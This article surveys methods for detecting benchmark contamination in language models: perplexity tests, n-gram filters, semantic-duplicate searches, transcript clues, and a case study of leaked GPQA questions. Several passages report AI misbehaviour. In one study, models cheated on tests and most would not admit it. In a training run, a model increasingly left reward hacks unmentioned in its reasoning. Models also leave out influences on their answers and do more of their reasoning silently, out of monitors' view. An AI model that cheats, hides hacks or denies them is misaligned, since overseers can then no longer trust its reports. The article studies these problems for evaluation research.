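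Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, either because they resembled the training data or because their items were so varied that one item did not help with another. Zawalski and colleagues suggest treating scores above 80% as a warning and comparing several models on the same benchmark. Most of the more than 40 recent models they tested scored well below 80%, with a few outliers on particular benchmarks.

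The test takes little compute, and about 100 items give a stable score. With 1,000 items of 200 tokens and five different context items for each, the model reads about 2.2 million tokens, less than 1% of the text in one run of BrowseComp by Mythos Preview.

### How further training hides the signal

Perplexity tests assume that a model is more confident about items it has seen than about similar items it has not. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether this holds for models that write a long chain of thought. For each of six benchmarks, including GPQA and two years of AIME, they trained models on a random half of the questions and tested whether ten detectors could tell that half from the other.

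The detectors had to work with eight responses that the contaminated model wrote to each question. The chains of thought used in training would have been a better target, but developers rarely publish those, so a real investigator wouldn't have them either.

In the first scenario, contamination happens while an ordinary model is learning to reason. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of clean data and test questions, with answers from a stronger reasoning model. They then briefly trained it on clean questions with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In the second scenario, the model can already reason, and contamination is the last training step. They fine-tuned four existing reasoning models on only the test questions and worked answers.

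The table shows the AUC of six detectors, averaged over the benchmarks. The last column is also an average over the four models.

| Detector and the evidence it uses | First scenario, after fine-tuning | First scenario, after reinforcement learning | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA: comparison with a reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| Loss: average log-probability | 75.5% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
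| Min-K%: least likely tokens | 75.0% | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| Max-K%: most likely tokens | 69.8% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| CDD: similarity of repeated answers | 55.8% | 55.3% | 52.0% |
| Verbatim: recitation | 52.8% | 52.2% | 53.1% |

Loss gives the same ranking as perplexity, since perplexity is a simple function of the average log-probability. LiRA did best at first, but it assumes access to data like the model's training data, which most investigators lack. Of the four detectors not in the table, one did moderately well at first (65.5%) and the others were close to chance throughout.

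Reinforcement learning weakened every detector that had worked. After a longer run of 156 steps, Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% all fell to roughly chance level. Developers of reasoning models often train for much longer than that.

The contaminated Qwen model had not simply lost the effect of seeing the questions, since more than half of its advantage remained after reinforcement learning while the evidence of contamination was disappearing. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% for a model with clean fine-tuning. Afterwards it scored 45.6%. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compare this score with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. A clean model that did have it scored 40.5%, so the fairer figure is about five points.

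Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping mostly reduces the influence of correct answers the model had thought unlikely, which are more common on unseen questions. Correct answers the model had thought more likely then drive the training. The model has more room to gain confidence on unseen questions than on seen ones, so the gap between them closes.

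The mathematical argument relies on simplifying assumptions, but an experiment supports it. GRPO lowered the Loss detector's AUC by 14.2 points with clipping and by only 2.2 points without it. A second training method showed the same pattern. Four more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination.

The second scenario is the more worrying one, because there the signal was weak from the start. Contamination raised the four models' average scores by between 2.7 and 11.8 points. The best detector, LiRA, managed an AUC of 60.4%. (The paper gives 58.7%, which leaves out the largest of the four models.)

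Generalization explains the failure. Much of what a model learns from long worked answers applies to other questions of the same kind, and the model does not settle on one fixed text for each question. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the model's confidence on the unseen half of a benchmark by about as much as on the seen half, so a detector that looks for a gap between the halves would miss the contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark, its scores also improved on both halves.

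Two of the ten detectors, CDD and Verbatim, rely on what the model writes, and both performed near chance in every condition. Verbatim is based on the test in which Wu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 to finish incomplete questions. It probably failed here partly because fine-tuning often covers only the answers, which can also defeat a watermark. Behavioural evidence can therefore disappear along with statistical evidence. But neither detector checks for details that the prompt did not supply, such as `edit_only`, and mathematics questions contain few such arbitrary details.

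The ten detectors did not include CoDeC. It might do better in the second scenario, because it scores the benchmark as a whole and doesn't need a gap between seen and unseen questions. It is unknown whether its signal would persist after reinforcement learning.

### Equivalent questions in Olmo 3's training data

Better access to the training data does not solve the problem of paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's data by meaning instead of wording, using an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers. For each test problem, a language model then judged whether any of the 100 closest training texts was a semantic duplicate, meaning that its content was the same or nearly the same.

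They found at least one duplicate for 77.5% of the CodeForces problems and for all 257 problems in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. None of the MBPP matches was an exact copy. MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from logical outlines, seemed to have no duplicates.

These figures depend a good deal on how deeply the researchers searched. Checking only the closest text for each CodeForces problem would have given a share of 28.4%. But a deeper search gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepted 1% of candidates, independently of each other, it would find a false duplicate for 63% of problems even if no real ones existed. The judge accepted close matches far more often than distant ones, so its decisions were not random. Even so, the CodeForces count is less reliable than the count of exact copies in ZebraLogic, which is easy to verify.

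A duplicate in the training data also need not have leaked from the benchmark. MBPP tasks are simple enough that programmers will have written equivalent exercises without ever seeing the benchmark. The duplicate's origin matters for judging the developer's conduct but hardly at all for judging whether the task was new to the model. The same is true of names that a model could learn from later software releases.

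Spiesberger and colleagues then tested whether a realistic number of duplicates would raise a score. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicated any given MBPP problem. They reproduced this rate with MuSR, where they could be confident that the original data was clean. They fine-tuned one copy of Olmo 3 on 10,000 ordinary examples. For another copy, they replaced 500 of these examples with rewritten MuSR problems, using four versions of each problem in half the benchmark.

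The clean copy scored 50.0% on MuSR. The contaminated copy scored 66.4% on the problems whose duplicates it had seen and 54.4% on the rest. For a Qwen3 model, the three scores were 53.6%, 65.6% and 52.0%. Seeing rewritten questions therefore clearly raised both models' scores on the original questions, but only the first model also improved on the others.

The rate of duplicates used in the experiment may not be realistic. It comes from easy programming tasks, which are unusually likely to have duplicates, and the researchers applied it to a benchmark that had none. A duplicate may also have more effect in a short final round of fine-tuning than in the much larger body of web text used for initial training. The experiment shows that an n-gram filter can miss material that affects scores, but not how much such material has inflated the scores of released models.

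Searching by meaning also takes a lot of computation. The embedding model had eight billion parameters, slightly more than the version of Olmo 3 that the researchers studied. Because training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, embedding the whole corpus once would have taken nearly 40% of the computation needed to train that version of Olmo 3. This probably explains why the researchers covered only 1% of the initial training data.

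### The rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model for German and English. People who examined its published training data soon found rephrased questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the model's technical report, confirms the finding in a revised version and explains how the questions got into the data.

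The questions were in QA-base, a dataset that was supposed to hold paraphrases of the practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in both languages. Benchmark files are usually labeled, for example "train" for practice questions and "test" for the real ones, and the team's software selected questions by label. GPQA has no practice questions, and its only file, which contains the test, is labeled "train" by default. The software therefore paraphrased the test questions and added machine translations into German. These included the questions in GPQA-Diamond, the subset on which developers usually report scores.

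The contamination was not apparent from the model's benchmark scores, which the team tracked during the second phase of training, when the data included QA-base. The GPQA-Diamond score rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, but the rise was gradual and other scores improved too. The score on MMLU's science and mathematics questions rose 9.0 points, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose 18.3. QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase, and the GPQA material was a fraction of that.

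A comparison with another model might have raised suspicion sooner. Soofi S has the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, but scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond in the first version of the report, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). On the other English tests of knowledge and general reasoning in the revised report, such as MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, the two models were within two points of each other. The large lead on GPQA-Diamond would be expected if the paraphrases had raised the score. It doesn't prove that they did, since Soofi S also had a big lead in competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. The size of the inflation remains unknown without a version of the model trained on clean data.

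The team checked the rest of QA-base and found the same mistake in three more benchmarks (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling), none of which it had used to evaluate the model. It removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models it had compared, and released a corrected dataset.

To prevent a repeat, it also now checks each dataset against a list of approved parts, based on the benchmark's original publication, and screens the final training data for n-gram overlap with its evaluations. The dataset check addresses the cause, but the n-gram screen would probably have missed this case, because the questions were paraphrases and half of the languages involved shared no wording with the original.

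Participants in the project told The Decoder that the incident shows the value of openness, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. That is fair, but openness also has a downside for developers. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that readers may wrongly conclude that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than other models, when it is just easier to inspect, and that this could discourage other developers from publishing their data.

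### Where the kinds of evidence disagree

The methods' results differ most clearly on AIME. Anthropic ran all three of its filters before training Claude Opus 4.5. It then searched the data by hand for descriptions of the benchmarks, questions, answers and fragments of them, and found little contamination for many evaluations. But the transcript with the unexplained 237 led Anthropic to AIME material the filters had missed.

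An n-gram filter that compares documents with the text of the questions is unlikely to catch every leak, because a solution or another model's response can reveal the answer while repeating very little of the question. A clean result from the filter should therefore carry little weight against a specific clue of contamination in a transcript.

On ZebraLogic, the data search and the model's behavior disagree in the opposite direction. The search found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, but Olmo 3 solved only 32.9% of the benchmark. Even if every puzzle it solved was among those copied, it failed on at least a third of the copies. The model was exposed to these puzzles beyond reasonable doubt, but its answers show that exposure often left no memory it could use.

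Anthropic had a similar case with CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. While preparing its results for Claude Mythos Preview, it found that most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs were in its training corpus. It then tested its models on new variants of the questions, and they scored slightly higher on the variants than on the originals. Judging by the overlap alone, one would have discarded the benchmark.

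If the models had been relying on remembered answers, they should have done worse on the variants, so the result is good evidence that memory of the answers was not inflating the scores by much. It is not conclusive, because the variants might have been a little easier, which would hide a small benefit from memory. Also, if a variant reuses a chart the model has already seen, familiarity with the chart could help on both versions. Still, a direct test of the score is more useful than a count of copies for deciding whether to report the score.

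Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU image benchmark, because it had no way to make variants of comparable difficulty. Without them, it could not measure the effect of memory, so it made the safer choice and left the score out. The omission does not mean that memory had a larger effect on MMMU-Pro than on CharXiv.

In these cases, a negative result from one method need not contradict a positive result from another, because the methods provide evidence about different things. A count of copies is evidence of exposure, a transcript can show memorization, and a comparison with new variants can estimate the effect on the score.

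### The methods side by side

For transcript clues, the table gives the cost of having a language model read one complete run of BrowseComp, as estimated earlier.

| | Transcript clues | n-gram overlap | Perplexity and related tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's answers, and for many clues its full reasoning and tool results | The training data | The model's probability for each token of a supplied text |
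| What it detects | Memory of an item, sometimes in use during the scored run | Exposure to copied text | Familiarity with an item's wording or with a benchmark's style |
| Typical misses | Memory that the model never shows, or that a summary of its reasoning omits | Paraphrases, translations, solutions without the question, and short quotations if the document is the denominator | Contamination before reinforcement learning, or through long worked answers |
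| False alarms | Details that the model inferred, guessed, looked up or learned from later public sources | Source passages without the question or answer, and stock phrases | Predictable text, and text that resembles the training data |
| Cost | Very little for a single remark; about $860 to $7,000 for a full audit, plus human checking | A search of the whole training corpus, which can exceed 20 trillion tokens, but without running a model | One or a few short model runs per item |

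## How often transcript evidence misleads

Whether to trust a flagged transcript depends partly on how many items the model had memorized. In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 items, a model has memorized 25. A clue appears in 40% of the transcripts for memorized items and 2% of the rest. A reviewer who flags every transcript with the clue will catch, on average, 10 memorized items and 9.5 clean ones (2% of 475). The reviewer misses the other 15 memorized items, and nearly half the flags are wrong even though the clue is 20 times as common on memorized items.

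The same clue would be much more reliable on a heavily contaminated benchmark. If the model had memorized 250 of the 500 items, the reviewer would flag 100 memorized items and 5 clean ones, so 95% of the flags would be correct. If it had memorized only 5 items, about 17% would be correct.

### Requiring a second clue

A reviewer can reduce false alarms by flagging only transcripts that contain two different clues. The table adds a second clue to the invented example, with the same rates as the first. In the row for related clues, among transcripts that contain the first clue, the second appears in 70% of the memorized ones and 50% of the clean ones.

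| Rule for flagging | Memorized items flagged (of 25) | Clean items flagged (of 475) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clue | 10 | 9.5 | 51% |
| Both clues, independent | 4 | 0.2 | 95% |
| Both clues, related | 7 | 4.8 | 60% |
| Either clue, independent | 16 | 18.8 | 46% |

Requiring two independent clues makes a flag very reliable, but the reviewer then misses 21 of the 25 memorized items. Related clues help much less, and clues from the same transcript are usually related. A model that happens to choose the original developers' approach to a bug may edit the same file, add a similar parameter and write a similar comment without having seen their fix. A reviewer who has noticed one match may also be quicker to see the next as suspicious.

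Better corroboration comes from outside the transcript. A reviewer who suspects that the model memorized a patch could search the training data, if it is available, or change the task and see whether the model still gives the old solution.

### Recollections that models invent

Models' claims to remember something are sometimes false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models produce plausible falsehoods because training and tests reward guessing more than expressing uncertainty. A benchmark that marks only the final answer does not penalize a model for naming a false source for a question.

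There seems to be no study of how often models claim to remember problems they cannot have seen. The closest evidence is that Dang and colleagues could not confirm 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims to remember Vietnamese exam questions. Those claims may not all be false memories, since Gemini could have seen some of the questions but named the wrong exam.

Problems written after a model's training ended would give a cleaner measure, because any claim to have seen one would be false. Researchers already test models on such problems to compare the results with those on older ones, so they would only need to search the transcripts for claims of recognition.

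Models may make up more when they reason for longer. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare pairs of things, such as the release dates of two films. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, the model declined to answer some questions for lack of information. With a limit of 64,000, it reasoned for longer and made up grounds for a yes or a no. A model could presumably make up a memory of having seen a benchmark question in the same way.

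Models' denials are also unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating during a test is different from remembering an answer, but the result is a good reason not to settle a suspicion of contamination by asking the model.

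### Good guesses and helpful prompts

Some matches with a reference solution occur because most competent programmers would write the same thing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the same task in separate sessions and compares the solutions. For django-11451, the login bug that GPT-5.2 partly recited for OpenAI, the solutions were identical to each other and to the gold patch. The model produced them in 4.5 seconds on average, without visible reasoning, so the method classed the task as contaminated.

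Memory is a reasonable explanation, but the repair is just one condition and a return, so a model that could easily work it out might also answer quickly and in the same way each time. The method would be more convincing if it gave a different result on equally short repairs the model could not have seen.

A model's general knowledge of a project also causes false alarms. When Liang and colleagues asked ten models to name the buggy file from a bug report alone, the models named the correct file for an average of 50% of the newer issues from the SWE-bench repositories. If the models had not seen the repairs for those issues, a reviewer who treated every correct file name as a sign of memorization would wrongly flag half of them.

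In recitation tests, the prompt may give away too much of the missing text. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) measured this effect in tests that give a model the start of a question and ask for the rest. For all seven models it tested, the share of questions flagged fell steeply as the number of missing words rose. Showing a fixed percentage of each question can hide this effect, because the first 80% of a 20-word question leaves four words to complete, while the first 80% of a 100-word question leaves 20. The benchmark's usual style can also help a model guess the ending, since many AIME questions end by asking for m + n.

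When the models received only the first 40% to 60% of a question, exact matches produced no false alarms on questions they could not have seen. This supports Wu and colleagues' main result for Qwen2.5, which used the first 60%. Testers who use longer openings should set a minimum number of missing words rather than a percentage.

Recitation tests also miss memorized questions when the wording differs from the training data. *The Illusion of Reasoning* reports a test in which Qwen2.5-Math received the first 40% of each question and made 16 attempts to continue it. At least one attempt reached the right answer for 39.8% of the GSM8K questions in their original wording, but only 17.6% of paraphrased ones. On MATH, the share fell from 38.6% to 19.1%. A tester who used the paraphrases would have seen less than half as much evidence of the same training.

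### Errors by auditor models

Auditor models can be very consistent on simple questions but much less consistent on difficult ones. Arcuschin and colleagues used one model to decide whether a piece of reasoning supported a yes or a no, and a stronger model agreed with it on 99.3% of responses. But changing the model that looked for illogical shortcuts in mathematical proofs nearly doubled the number flagged.

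Deciding whether a model memorized a patch is more like judging proofs than doing an easy labelling task, because the auditor has to imagine what a competent programmer who hadn't seen the original patch would have written. Close agreement on easy labelling is therefore little reason to trust an auditor's judgments about memorization.

*Cross-Context Verification* reports a classifier that made no errors when it separated 15 runs with contaminated behaviour from 30 with genuine reasoning. The contaminated runs were also about three times as fast, averaging 5.8 seconds compared with 18.5. However, the researchers did not know what was in the model's training data, so they labelled the runs by how the model behaved. The result therefore shows that several signs of recall tend to occur together, but not that they correctly identify exposure.

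The sample is also too small to rule out a high error rate. Even with reliable labels and independent runs, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 10% after zero errors in 30 clean runs, and the miss rate could be 18% after zero errors in 15 contaminated runs. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest.

### Influences that models do not report

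A model's reasoning may omit what determined its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

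If models disclosed remembered answers at Claude's rate and never falsely claimed to remember one, the lack of a disclosure would be very weak evidence that a model hadn't used memory. A reader who initially saw a 20% chance that an answer came from memory should lower that estimate only to about 16%.

Disclosure rates from hint experiments may not apply to material memorized in training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that these experiments use one known cue and measure one kind of behaviour chosen in advance. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's faithfulness (how well its stated reasoning matches the cause of its answer) varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

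A more basic difference is also that a hint is text in the prompt, which a model can quote and researchers can remove, while a memory is stored across the model's weights. The model may be unable to identify an answer as coming from a particular document, so it might disclose memories less often than hints. However, some of the hints resemble cheating, and a model might be more likely to disclose that it recognizes a famous problem than that it used a leaked answer.

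Singh's programming tasks, which have arbitrary answers, would allow a direct test. Researchers could let exposed and unexposed models reason before answering, then count how often each group mentions recalling the answer. Any such remark from an unexposed model would be false.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unreported influences without planting hints. They asked 15 leading models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general bias towards yes or no. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

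These low rates for reasoning models are weak evidence about contamination, because the method can detect a hidden influence only if it leads to contradictory answers. A model that remembers the correct answers will answer consistently, so this test would not detect its memorization.

Training can make models less open about how they reached an answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis in Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon of a small training run, not used in any released model, in which the training signal also covered the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

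Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same amount, the number that the model mentioned would have fallen by about 10%, and a reviewer who relied on what the model wrote could have concluded that hacking was declining. An auditor who compares two models by searching for phrases such as "I recall this problem" could make a similar mistake, because the model with fewer such phrases may just have had more training that discouraged them.

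None of this affects clues that don't depend on an admission, such as GPT-5.2's mention of `edit_only`.

### The decline of visible reasoning

A correct answer without adequate working, like the 237 in the AIME transcript, is a clue to contamination only if the model could not have done the missing work silently. It is becoming harder to assume that it couldn't. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let others follow what a model is doing are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

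The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

AIME contestants have three hours for 15 questions, an average of 12 minutes each. A model as strong as GPT-6 Astra could plausibly solve a whole question silently, not just the last few steps, so an unexplained correct answer from it would be much weaker evidence of memory. As a hypothetical example, if a model exposed to the questions gives such answers on half of them, the likelihood ratio is 50 when an unexposed model does so on 1%, but only 1.25 when it does so on 40%.

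This clue will probably continue to lose value. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model (the version before fine-tuning) has lower perplexity on general text, as opposed to benchmark items. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Since initial training aims to improve prediction, which lowers perplexity, better models will tend to leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

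Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This suggests that a long transcript is more likely than a short one to contain an unguarded remark. However, the models were explicitly told to omit the content, so the tests don't show that models hide memories of benchmarks on their own initiative.

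Reviewers should give more weight to details that a model could not work out through silent reasoning, such as the exact wording of a warning message chosen in a private discussion. For clues that a model could produce by calculation, reviewers need to know how often the same model gives unexplained correct answers to new questions of similar difficulty. A rate measured on a model from a year earlier may be far too low.

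### Why published examples say little about frequency

Researchers publish striking transcripts, such as the single recitation per model that OpenAI printed from its probe of SWE-bench Verified. These examples can establish that contamination exists but not how common it is, because readers don't see the transcripts the researchers left out.

A large search will also turn up coincidences. Four models making five attempts at each of 500 tasks produce 10,000 transcripts. A match that has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in a given transcript without exposure would appear about ten times, and a report that printed only the best of these would look persuasive. A match with a one in a million chance would have only about a 1% chance of appearing anywhere, so the size of the search matters much less for extremely surprising details than for moderately surprising ones.

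Readers can also trust published examples too much. *Cross-Context Verification* labelled the task astropy-13236 as suspect in advance because earlier reports described Claude Opus 4.5 reproducing the task's code comments. In the paper's own test, the model wrote five different solutions with visible reasoning, taking 16.8 seconds on average, and the method reclassified the task as genuine problem-solving.

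The new label is consistent with Claude having recited the pre-repair code for OpenAI. It doesn't prove that the model had never seen the repair, because a model can see a solution and still write others. The paper reasonably concludes that contamination depends on the problem, the model and the time of the test. A striking transcript from one model should not serve as proof that the task is contaminated for another.

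To estimate how common a clue is, reviewers need to read a random sample of transcripts and report every result, including the uninteresting ones. If they found a clear clue in 4 of 100 sampled transcripts, the true share of transcripts with the clue would probably be between about 2% and 10%. The share of memorized items could be higher or lower than the share of transcripts with the clue.

### An experiment to measure the error rates

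Researchers could measure false alarms and misses by controlling what a model has seen. They would write several hundred new items, keep them private and split them at random into two halves. They would then train two copies of a model on the same data, adding a different half of the items to each copy's training set. Only one of the two models would have seen any given item, so differences in difficulty between the halves could not distort the comparison.

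The training copies should resemble real leaks, with some exact and others paraphrased, translated or contained in discussions that give away the answer. The number of copies should also vary. Both models should then go through reinforcement learning on clean data, since Han Wang and colleagues found that this hides the statistical signs of contamination. Nobody knows whether it also hides the signs that a person would notice.

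Both models would take the test several times under ordinary conditions. If the model that had seen an item passed it in nine of ten runs and the other model passed it in three of ten, exposure probably raised the score on that item. A recitation test would show which items each model could reproduce. The researchers would then have separate records of exposure, memorization and effect on the score.

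Human reviewers and auditor models would read the transcripts in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. They would have the same reference solutions as in a real audit and would estimate the probability of memorization for each transcript. The researchers would choose a threshold in advance and report how many clean transcripts each reviewer flagged and how many exposed ones each missed. They should report misses separately for items where exposure raised the pass rate, because memorization that didn't affect the pass rate doesn't distort the score. A second group could read summaries instead of the full reasoning, to show how much accuracy outsiders lose when they can't see it.

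Reliable error rates would let evaluators estimate the total number of memorized items even when many individual flags are wrong:

share memorized = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the invented benchmark, the reviewer flagged 3.9% of items. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 40%, the formula estimates that 1.9 / 38, or 5%, of items were memorized, which matches the true count of 25. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate substantially. If researchers had found 20 false alarms in 1,000 independent clean transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and the estimate would range from 34 memorized items down to 11.

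Separate studies have already done most parts of this experiment. Singh trained matched add-ons on opposite halves of his tasks, and Sander and colleagues trained models from scratch with different numbers of benchmark copies. Han Wang and colleagues' contaminated Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.7%, against 33.3% for a clean version, so the exposure raised its score. They assessed the responses with automatic detectors, but their code is public, so others could train models the same way and have human reviewers read the transcripts.

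Hu and colleagues tested whether a model's reasoning reveals that it saw a text in training, but they used passages from books and papers and inferred exposure largely from publication dates. Anthropic and Cursor had auditor models examine real benchmark runs, but had no independent record of which answers came from memory. No published study seems to have asked blinded reviewers to rate ordinary benchmark transcripts from models with known exposure.

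Error rates measured on small models might not apply to the strongest ones, which can do more reasoning silently. A developer could get a better estimate for a strong model, without a second training run, by adding a few hundred unpublished items to the training data of a model it intends to release and keeping a random set of similar items out. It would have to exclude both sets from its reported scores, but it could then compare its auditors' judgments with a record of what the model had seen.
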